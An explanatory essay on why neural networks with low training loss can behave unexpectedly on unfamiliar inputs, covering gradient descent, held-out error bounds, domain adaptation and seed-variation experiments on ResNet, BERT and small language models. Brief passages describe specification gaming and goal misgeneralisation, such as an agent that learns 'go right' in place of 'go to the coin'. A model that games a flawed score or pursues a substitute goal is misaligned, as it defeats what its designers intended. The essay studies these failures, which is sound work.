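# Why trained neural networks can act unexpectedly outside their training distribution despite low training loss

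## Training selects a network by its score

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, scoring its outputs and changing the weights to improve the score, until the network does well. The trained network can be accurate on those examples, and on new ones of the same kind, but still produce unexpected outputs on a different kind of input.

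### Written rules and selected rules

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the computer should do. For example, in the programming language Python, a piece of quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A programmer can implement this rule in a line or two of code that stores the opening mark and prints it again at the end. Anyone who reads those lines can work out what the program will do with any text, including text that nobody has tried. Any mistake in the rule also appears in those lines.

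The alternative is to search for a program. Cotra explains this with tic-tac-toe in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*. Someone who plays the game badly cannot write a strong strategy, but can list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the one that wins most often. They need a template for strategies (the moves so far go in, a legal next move comes out) and a way of keeping score, but they don't need to understand why the winning strategy works.

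A neural network is a template of this kind, and its weights are the blanks. Cotra's miniature example has three input numbers, ten weights and two outputs. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, replaces any negative sum with zero, and then repeats these steps with the next layer of weights. Each way of filling in the ten blanks gives a different function, and so a different candidate program for the task. Networks in practical use are far larger, with up to trillions of weights according to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians.

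Developers therefore "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge", as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts it. OpenAI's researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which makes a network easier to analyse. They then stripped a model down to the smallest set of connections that could still choose the right closing quotation mark. These connections detect which mark opened the text and copy it to the end. They could do the task alone, and the model failed without them. Training had apparently produced the rule a programmer would write, but the researchers had to dissect the network to find it instead of reading it in the code. They did this for one simple behaviour in models much smaller than leading commercial ones, and large parts of these models remain unexplained.

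### One step of training

Every tic-tac-toe strategy could be tried, but a network with billions of weights has too many possible settings for that. Training instead starts from a random setting and improves it in small steps. The score that guides these steps is the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match what the training examples call for. A language model, for instance, predicts text one fragment at a time, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. This loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right fragment and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

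To lower the loss, the procedure computes its gradient. This is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed where they were. Moving every weight against its slope lowers the loss, provided the step is small. Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step would be slow, so the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of them each time. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the update as

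$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $B$ is the batch, $L_B$ is the loss on that batch and $\nabla_\theta L_B$ is its gradient. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, but a single number, the random seed, fixes both, so reusing the seed can reproduce the run.

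A network with two weights can illustrate the update. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, both weights start at 1, and the batch holds one example, the input (1, 2) with target output 5. The network outputs 1 + 2 = 3, so the squared-error loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. The slope of the loss is 2 × (3 − 5) × 1 = −4 for the first weight and 2 × (3 − 5) × 2 = −8 for the second. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.2 to 1.2 and the second by 0.4 to 1.4. The output on (1, 2) is now 4, and the loss has fallen to 1.

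Even in this example, the change in each weight depends on the other weights. If the second weight had started at 2, the output would already have been 5 and the first weight would not have changed. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the training procedure evaluates the gradient at the current setting of the whole network, so every weight can affect the change in every other. This is one reason it is hard to say what any single weight is for.

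The formula contains the current weights, a step length and some training examples, but no term for inputs outside the training set or for what the designers want. The designers' intentions affect training only through choices they made beforehand, mainly the layout of the network, the examples and the loss.

### What an update does to other inputs

The absence of an input from the formula does not protect the output on that input from change. The network uses the same weights for everything, so a step that corrects one answer shifts others. The two-weight network gives these outputs before and after its single update:

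| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the training example | 3 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3.6 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 14 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The largest change fell on an input that took no part in the update. Whether 14 is a better answer than 10 for that input is a question that the procedure never raised. The size of the change follows from the arithmetic. If $x$ is the training input, $f(x)$ the output on it before the update, $y$ the wanted output and $x'$ some other input, then the output on $x'$ changes by

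$$-\eta \cdot 2\,(f(x) - y) \cdot (x_1x'_1 + x_2x'_2)$$

The middle factor is the error on the training example. The last factor measures how much the two inputs rely on the same weights in the same direction. It is 20 for (0, 10) and zero for (2, −1), which is why the output for (2, −1) did not change.

Large classifiers follow a similar pattern. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives an approximation for small steps in which the effect of one example on another again depends on the error on the first and on the similarity between the two. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the network's outputs on them respond in similar ways to changes in the weights. The effect also depends on what the network currently predicts for the second input. Ren tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a large learning rate to make the effects visible. One update on a picture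 of a 4 raised the network's probability of "4" both for that picture and for a picture of a 9, which has a similar shape, but barely changed the prediction for a 0.

Without this spillover, a network would only be a lookup table. *The training response law explains how deep neural networks learn* (2022) describes the favourable case, in which an update on one picture of a car shifts the predictions for other pictures of cars in a similar way and doesn't change those for pictures without cars. Many such shifts add up to a general ability to recognise cars. Ren likewise found that the network's similarity between inputs usually agrees with how similar they look to people.

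In Ren's experiment, the unwanted effect on the nines faded as training neared its end, probably because the training set contained nines, and updates on them kept bringing the probability of "4" back down. Every update also changes the network's output on kinds of input missing from the training set, but no later update corrects that output, so it ends up as a by-product of corrections made for other inputs.

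Modern language models are trained in several stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples. They then apply fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A reward is a score that training tries to increase, unlike a loss, which it tries to reduce. At every stage, developers supply examples or a score, and training changes the weights accordingly.

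### Training data, held-out data and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a post office wants a network that can read the handwritten digits in postcodes. Clerks copy digits from several thousand envelopes and label each one to create the training data. The stream of envelopes that supplies these examples is the training distribution, which includes how often each digit and style of handwriting appears.

Before training, the clerks set aside a few hundred of the labelled digits as held-out data. These come from the same stream as the training digits, but the network isn't trained on them, so its accuracy on them shows whether it can handle new digits or has merely memorised old ones. Lavie and colleagues likewise define generalisation, the usual aim of training, as accurate prediction on new data from the same distribution.

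Then a letter arrives from a country where people write sevens with a bar through the stem, which nobody in the district does. The barred seven is out of distribution (OOD) for this network, meaning that the training distribution rarely or never produces such an input. Being OOD is a matter of degree. If one local envelope in fifty thousand had a barred seven, the training data would probably contain none, and even if it contained one, a mistake on it would hardly change the average score. The held-out digits would be little help in catching the mistake because they came from the same envelopes.

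### Three causes of unwanted behaviour

When the digit reader sends a letter to the wrong town, the simplest explanation is that the network fits its training data poorly. It may have too few weights or too little training, and misread even the ordinary digits it trained on. Its training loss is then still high, so anyone who checks it can see the problem. More training or a larger network may well fix it.

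A second possibility is a faulty score. If the office awards a point for each correct digit and nothing for passing an illegible envelope to a clerk, a guess never scores worse than a referral and sometimes scores better, so training favours a network that guesses at every ink blot. The loss is low, and more training only strengthens the habit. Levine gives the example of a company that builds a content recommender to benefit its users but measures success by the time they spend on the platform. Material that leaves them angry or anxious can score well because it holds their attention. AI safety researchers usually call it "specification gaming" when a system's behaviour exploits a flaw in what its designers specified.

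The barred seven illustrates undetermined behaviour. The loss is low and penalises every misread digit, but the examples do not determine how the network will read a seven of this shape, and training runs with equal scores can produce networks that read it differently. Similarly, in the two-weight network, every pair of weights for which $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ has a loss of zero on the training example, but the output on the input (0, 10) can be any number, depending on the pair. A solution is a setting of the weights that reaches low loss, together with the function it computes. Underspecification means that a training procedure can return many solutions with equal held-out scores and different behaviour elsewhere. The procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these solutions over others that fit equally well.

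A low training loss does not determine how a network behaves outside its training distribution, so the network can act unexpectedly there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes systems that become incompetent on unfamiliar inputs from systems that stay competent but advance the wrong goal. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that it can occur even when the designers' specification is correct.

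A fairly practical way to tell a faulty score from undetermined behaviour is to imagine that the troublesome input had been in the training set and ask how the score would have rated the network's output. Guessing at a blot would have lost no points and occasionally gained one, so the score is at fault. Misreading a barred seven would have raised the loss, so the score was sound but the training examples did not cover enough cases.

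A faulty score is worth distinguishing from undetermined behaviour because the remedies differ. A faulty score has to be replaced, while undetermined behaviour calls for more examples or some other influence on which solution training returns. More examples are hard to supply for inputs that nobody has thought of. In a broad sense, the choice of examples is also part of the specification, so an office that forgot about foreign sevens did specify its task badly. The word "underspecification" can blur the distinction, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts it among the common reasons why a training objective fails to capture what people intend.

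Actual failures can combine faults in what developers asked for and measured with behaviour that training left undetermined, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also points out. Levine's imagined tool for proving mathematical inequalities has both problems. It proves a weaker statement than the mathematician meant because its task was loosely defined, and its success rate is high because the benchmark consists largely of short, routine problems. Training also left its behaviour undetermined on boundary cases, such as a denominator of zero, which were rare in the training data, and it breaks down on them. It still passes its held-out test because the test problems reuse the forms of the training problems, so the breakdown goes unnoticed until someone uses the tool.

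## What a low loss proves and what it leaves open

A low training loss shows that a network does well on its training examples, but it doesn't alone show how the network will do on new inputs, even inputs of the same kind. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". Standard networks still reached near-perfect accuracy on the training images, but they did badly on new images because the random labels had no relation to what the images showed.

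A network doesn't need to be enormous to memorise data this way. Levine cites a result that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any set of labels for $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For 10,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 20,784 weights.

Classical learning theory links training error to accuracy on new examples, but its guarantees apply only to families of functions too limited to fit arbitrary labels, so they don't cover networks that can fit random labels. The simplest guarantee for those networks comes from held-out data.

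### The guarantee from held-out data

Suppose the post office's digit reader makes no mistakes on 10,000 held-out digits. Its true error rate $\varepsilon$, the share of all digits from the same stream of envelopes that it would misread, could still be above zero. The chance of reading 10,000 independent digits correctly is $(1-\varepsilon)^{10{,}000}$, which is at most $e^{-10{,}000\,\varepsilon}$. This upper limit falls to 5% when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03%, so a network with a higher error rate than that would have less than a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the general rule for a network that makes no errors on $m$ held-out examples. With confidence $1-\delta$,

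$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Even if the network misread 100 of the 10,000 digits, another of Langford's formulas would put its true error rate at no more than about 1.3%, again with 95% confidence. That confidence level means the test procedure gives too low a bound in at most one test in twenty, not that this particular network has a 95% chance of being accurate.

The rule counts errors, but a low held-out loss also implies few errors. If a network assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so the logarithmic loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.001 on the held-out digits therefore means that the network misclassifies at most 0.14% of them.

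The rule doesn't depend on the network's size or how it learned, so it applies even to networks that nobody understands. It does require the held-out examples to be drawn independently from a single distribution, which Langford describes as the only unverifiable assumption in his model. The post office might easily violate this assumption. If bad handwriting tends to spoil all five digits of a postcode together, 10,000 digits from 2,000 envelopes may provide little more evidence than 2,000 independent digits, and the bound rises to about 0.15%.

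The other condition is that the developers settle on the network before they see how it does on the held-out examples. In practice they often compare many networks on the same examples and keep the best. The cost of this is smaller than one might expect, according to Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If developers choose from a fixed list of $N$ candidates, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the winner's true error rate exceeds its held-out error rate by at most

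$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Because $N$ enters the formula only through its logarithm, even 100 million candidates and 20,000 held-out examples give a gap of 2.4 percentage points at 99% confidence. (The paper prints 3.4 points, the formula's result for 10,000 examples.) Goldblum and colleagues use this result to explain why, in a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, the best networks on two popular image benchmarks kept almost the same ranking on newly collected test images. The networks' scores did fall, which Recht and colleagues attributed to slight changes in the distribution rather than to overuse of the old test sets.

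### When the mix of inputs changes

The guarantee no longer holds once the inputs come from a different distribution, because it rests on inequalities that relate the average over a sample to the average over the distribution that produced the sample. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool of this type, does not hold from one distribution to another.

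The old loss and the new one are still related. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in training, $q(x)$ its frequency in deployment and $\ell(x)$ the network's loss on it. The average loss in training is the sum of $p(x)\,\ell(x)$ over all inputs. If the right answers stay the same, the average loss in deployment is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) \;=\; \sum_{p(x)>0} p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x) \;+\; \sum_{p(x)=0} q(x)\,\ell(x)$$

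The first sum on the right is the old loss with each input weighted by $q(x)/p(x)$. The last sum covers inputs that the training distribution never produces. $x$ can also stand for a whole kind of input, such as barred sevens, provided the mix of inputs within each kind stays the same.

Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.01% of training and half of deployment. Its weight is 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000, while the weight of everything else is about a half. A network that gets only the rare inputs wrong, and gets all of them wrong, has an error rate of 0.01% on the training distribution and 50% in deployment. Held-out data could easily miss the fault, since 10,000 examples contain none of the rare kind with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%, and if they contain one, the network still scores 99.99%.

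A perfect score on 10,000 held-out examples bounds the error rate at 0.03%, but multiplying this by 5,000 gives 150%, which is too high to be a useful bound. To guarantee a deployment error of at most 1% this way, the model would have to get about 1.5 million held-out examples right without a mistake. If the developers could draw their test examples from the deployment distribution, 300 would be enough.

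Where training supplies no examples, the weight is infinite and no amount of held-out data helps. The two-weight network, for instance, could output any number on (0, 10) and still have zero training loss, so its squared error there has no upper limit. To bound the error on such inputs, theorists have to assume something about them. One result in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), for example, relies on the assumption that the loss is small where the training distribution is uninformative.

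### A coin at the end of a corridor

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's choice of goal. For example, an agent starts in the middle cell of a corridor of eleven cells and can step left or right. In every training episode, a coin lies in the rightmost cell. The loss for an episode is 0 if the agent reaches the coin within ten steps and 1 if it doesn't.

"Go right" and "go to the coin" are two candidate programs for this task. Both reach the coin every time, so both have a loss of zero on training episodes and on any number of held-out ones. Which of them gradient descent finds depends on its inductive bias, since the loss is the same for both. (CoinRun, a video game that features in experiments on goal misgeneralisation, has a similar layout.)

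If the coin instead appears with equal probability in any of the ten cells other than the agent's, "go to the coin" still always works. "Go right" picks up the coin if it is anywhere to the agent's right, but fails if it is to the left, which happens half the time.

If the designers place the coin at random in a share $\alpha$ of the training episodes, the average loss of "go right" becomes $\alpha/2$, while the loss of "go to the coin" stays at zero.

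| Share of training episodes with a random coin | Average loss of "go right" | Chance that it never fails in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 61% |
| 1% | 0.005 | practically zero |
| 100% | 0.5 | practically zero |

Any share above zero breaks the tie in principle, but a small share leaves only a small difference in success rate. At 1%, an agent that ignores the coin still succeeds in 99.5% of training episodes, so designers who stop training at 99% success will accept it.

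*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports experiments of this type, in which a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguished the true goal from a substitute. At some small values of $\alpha$, agents trained on ordinarily sampled levels learned the substitute. Other agents trained on levels selected for high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. In the Cheese in the Corner environment, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the true goal when $\alpha$ was 1%, and some did so at lower values. In most cases these methods selected the distinguishing levels more often than ordinary sampling would, which raised their effective share and therefore the penalty for learning the wrong rule. They can only do this if some of the possible levels distinguish the two goals.

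Even when the coin is moved, different programs can still have the same loss. If the coin is the only yellow object in the corridor, "go to the yellow object" has zero loss wherever the coin lies, and it will behave differently from "go to the coin" only when another yellow object appears. Each new type of episode rules out only the candidate programs that fail on it.

### A bound that spans two distributions

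Domain adaptation is the study of learning from one distribution, the source, for use on another, the target. The reweighting formula needs the frequencies of inputs in both, which are rarely available. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that replaces them with quantities that are mostly easier to estimate. It applies to tasks with two possible answers. Let $H$ be the set of functions that the network could compute under some setting of its weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in $H$ satisfies

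$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The left side is the error rate on the target distribution. The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the training distribution, which we can estimate from held-out data.

Two functions in $H$ may disagree at different rates on source inputs and target inputs. The distance $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of functions in $H$. Estimating it requires a sample of target inputs, but not their labels.

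In the corridor, let the input be the coin's position and the answer be the correct first step, left or right. "Go right" and "go to the coin" never disagree when the coin is at the right end, and they disagree half the time when its position is random. Half the distance is therefore at least 0.5 if $H$ contains both. The bound then allows an error rate of 50% or more for both rules, even though "go right" fails half the time and "go to the coin" never fails. Because the bound holds for every function in $H$ at once, it cannot distinguish between two functions with the same source error. For a large network, the distance will often be even greater, because $H$ is likely to contain pairs that agree on nearly all source inputs and disagree on most others.

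The square-root term accounts for estimating the distance from a finite sample. It shrinks as $m'$, the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, grows. It increases with $d$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $H$, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in $H$ can label in every possible way.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single function in $H$ achieves. Suppose the digit reader is used in a country where people write a 1 with a long upstroke, so that it looks like a 7 from home. If the same shape means 7 at home and 1 abroad, every function must get it wrong in one of the two places, and $\lambda$ is large if the shape is common in both. Neither the training data nor unlabelled foreign envelopes can show this, because the training data contain only home labels and the shapes on the envelopes look familiar.

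Estimating $\lambda$ therefore takes labelled examples from the target distribution. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of these to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that $\lambda$ is usually intractable to compute for practical sets of functions and often makes the bound very loose. Its alternative bound replaces $\lambda$ with the distance between the correct labellings of the two distributions, but that distance also depends on the correct labels in the target.

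Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of five types of product, using a classifier that labelled each review positive or negative. They took $\lambda$ to be negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. To estimate the distance, they trained a second classifier to tell the source and target products apart, since distributions that are easy to tell apart are far apart by this measure. With clothing reviews as the target and book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance alone was well above 0.5, so the bound was too high to be a useful estimate of the error rate. They also left out the square-root term, which would have been nearly 10 for their classifier and 5,000 unlabelled reviews, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The estimated distances were still informative, because more distant sources led to more errors on the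 target. A developer could use such a measure to choose between sources of training data, but not to certify a network for a new distribution.

### No free lunch, and the reply

Every guarantee about performance on unfamiliar inputs seems to need an assumption about those inputs, and the no-free-lunch theorems show why. Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs missing from the training set. With two labels, that average is 50%, the same as guessing.

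Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers. Suppose each set has the label 0 or 1, and the training data give the labels of six sets. The other two can have the labels 00, 01, 10 or 11, and all four combinations fit the training data equally well. If these combinations are equally likely, any prediction for either set has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method produced it.

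In another version of the theorem, which doesn't average over labellings, every learning method has some task on which it probably does badly while a different method succeeds perfectly. Neither version conflicts with the held-out guarantee, which only measures how well a network has done. On randomly labelled data, a network would score about 50% on new held-out examples, and the guarantee would correctly give a high error rate.

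Goldblum and colleagues reply that the assumption of equally likely labellings does not describe real data. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all random sequences are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the sequence can output it. The chance that a random string of bits can be output by a program at least 21 bits shorter is less than one in a million. If real labels compress well, they were almost certainly not drawn uniformly from all labellings.

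Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained networks to compress labels. When ten classes are equally common, recording a label takes about 3.3 bits. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, recording it using the network's prediction takes only about 0.15 bits. The file must also include the network itself, but its size is spread over all the labels. Even with the network included, the compressed labels for two standard image datasets and most of the tables of data they tried were much shorter than random labels would be. In another experiment, they rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and used them to train a network designed for pictures. It performed well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. They conclude that real tasks share enough structure for one method to succeed on many of them.

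Sterkenburg and colleagues are more cautious about explanations of this kind. The simplicity of an individual function depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that links this simplicity to accuracy on new examples without an assumption about the data. They consider the claim that real data favour simple functions a substantive assumption that needs justification.

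Even if Goldblum and colleagues are right, their reply concerns new examples from the training distribution, and they distinguish the theorems from failures on out-of-distribution inputs. In the corridor, the correct first steps in training are perfectly compressible because both rules are short programs that reproduce them. "Go right" is probably shorter, because it doesn't have to locate the coin.

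## Training runs with equal scores that behave differently

The corridor example shows that two rules can score equally on every training episode, but not that a real training procedure ever produces different rules on different runs. The most direct way to find out is to train a network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. If the runs have equal held-out scores but behave differently on other inputs, the data and the loss did not determine the behaviour on those inputs.

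### A test that changes only the seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) turned this comparison into a general test for underspecification. The 2022 published version applies that term to a "pipeline", the full procedure of training and validating a predictor.

Varying the random seed helps separate two explanations for a failure. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Winkler and colleagues on a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. If the ink carried information that the rest of the picture lacked, the most accurate network on the training distribution would have to use it, and every run should fail in the same way on unmarked skin. If the training data don't determine the behaviour, runs with equal scores should fail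 in different ways.

A standard epidemic model with only two adjustable numbers illustrates the second case. The numbers are $\beta$, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and $D$, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. Infections grow by about 10% a day both with $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the starting value of $D$ determined the forecast.

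Nobody can list all the solutions with equal scores for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample them by retraining with new seeds. They check that the networks' held-out scores are nearly equal, then run stress tests, which are evaluations that each probe one behaviour. A stress test might score subgroups separately, use inputs from a shifted distribution, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

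Researchers then check whether the networks' scores vary more on the stress test than on held-out data, whether the differences are systematic or could be noise, and whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score. If the held-out score is predictive, the networks probably didn't have equal held-out scores to begin with. Training with a few dozen seeds finds only some of the possible solutions, so the method can miss underspecification.

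### Damaged photographs and an unfamiliar camera

For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet dataset. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pre-trained on 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 times. They stress-tested the networks on ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, both in percentage points.

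| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 runs | 30 BiT runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard ones. With 50,000 test images, independent errors on individual images would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Runs that scored slightly higher on the standard images did not reliably score higher on the damaged ones, although 50 runs are too few to exclude a weak relationship. Pre-training BiT on far more data raised accuracy on every test, but its accuracy still varied between runs, and it varied more than ResNet-50's on images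 with altered contrast.

Accuracy on ObjectNet varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but runs with similar accuracy often disagreed on individual images. On average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of this increase is expected because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

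D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Their ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, and a small sample exaggerates such variation. However, a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes still gave a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the true variation were the same. Two of the networks also assigned probabilities that were similarly reliable on all four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

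A companion experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between runs for some skin types. Of the two types with the widest variation, one had a p-value of 0.29, so sampling noise could explain the variation, and the other had a p-value of 0.03. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe both systems as research precursors of medical applications, so these laboratory results point to a risk but don't document harm to patients.

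### One hundred copies of BERT

The differences between runs can be much larger in language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's BERT language model to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started with the same pre-trained weights and learned from the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

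On held-out MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset built to expose rules based on word overlap. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule fails on every pair below because the first sentence does not imply the second.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
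|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

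Random guessing would score 50%, so a copy that scores 0% on the first type of sentence is giving the wrong answer every time, as the overlap rule would. Averaged over all five types, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best copies were far from perfect. The seed affected how far a copy departed from the overlap rule.

The copies also had a lot in common. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the held-out MNLI examples. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. On the HANS sentences where the overlap rule gives the correct answer, every copy scored at least 93%. Nearly all of them failed completely on the passive sentences in the last row of the table.

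McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would vary even more if the pre-training were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues later pre-trained BERT five times, fine-tuned each version 20 times, and reported that results on this kind of test also depend on the pre-training seed. They also tested networks fine-tuned to rate the similarity of two sentences. All of these networks scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on that task, but the correlation between their judgements about professions and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

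McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many equally good weight settings, and that the seed determines which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that the copies that did relatively well on the overlap sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of weight settings with higher loss between them.

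### Runs that fall into two groups

In some experiments, training runs divide clearly into those that extend a rule to unfamiliar inputs and those that don't. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to tell whether two objects in a picture are identical. They fine-tuned one type of CLIP network, pre-trained to match images with captions, on pairs of random squiggles. They then tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

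Four of the five seeds produced networks with nearly 100% accuracy on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, while the fifth did much worse on all three. A different CLIP network, fine-tuned on handwritten characters, split three to two. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, only the order of the training examples varied between these runs. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Only two of the eight combinations of network and training set produced a gap between runs on all three tests.

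In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of seeds to train small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed on the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The share of runs in the high-accuracy cluster rose with model size. Someone who trains a single model at each size could mistake a lucky seed for an ability that appears suddenly at a certain scale.

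Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the largest loss on any single digit, which changes smoothly. They checked this because the original score counts a whole sum as wrong if one digit is wrong, which might have created the clusters. They also found that models with a single layer added numbers of the training lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones, whatever the seed and however wide the layer was.

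The same team ran an experiment on Qwen2.5, a family of pre-trained language models. In each of 80 runs, they replaced the weights in the last layers with random ones and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. Some scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, and the others scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all 80 runs scored roughly 25% or better. A model three times as large reached that level in all its runs with only 10%.

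This shows that the random seed can determine whether a language model acquires a skill, but the runs did not score equally on their training task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) has a similar limitation, since it reports that scores on a fixed benchmark varied between fine-tuning runs by roughly twice the sampling error researchers usually quote. Neither experiment repeats the BERT comparison, in which runs scored equally on one test and differently on another.

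### Lucky seeds and real differences

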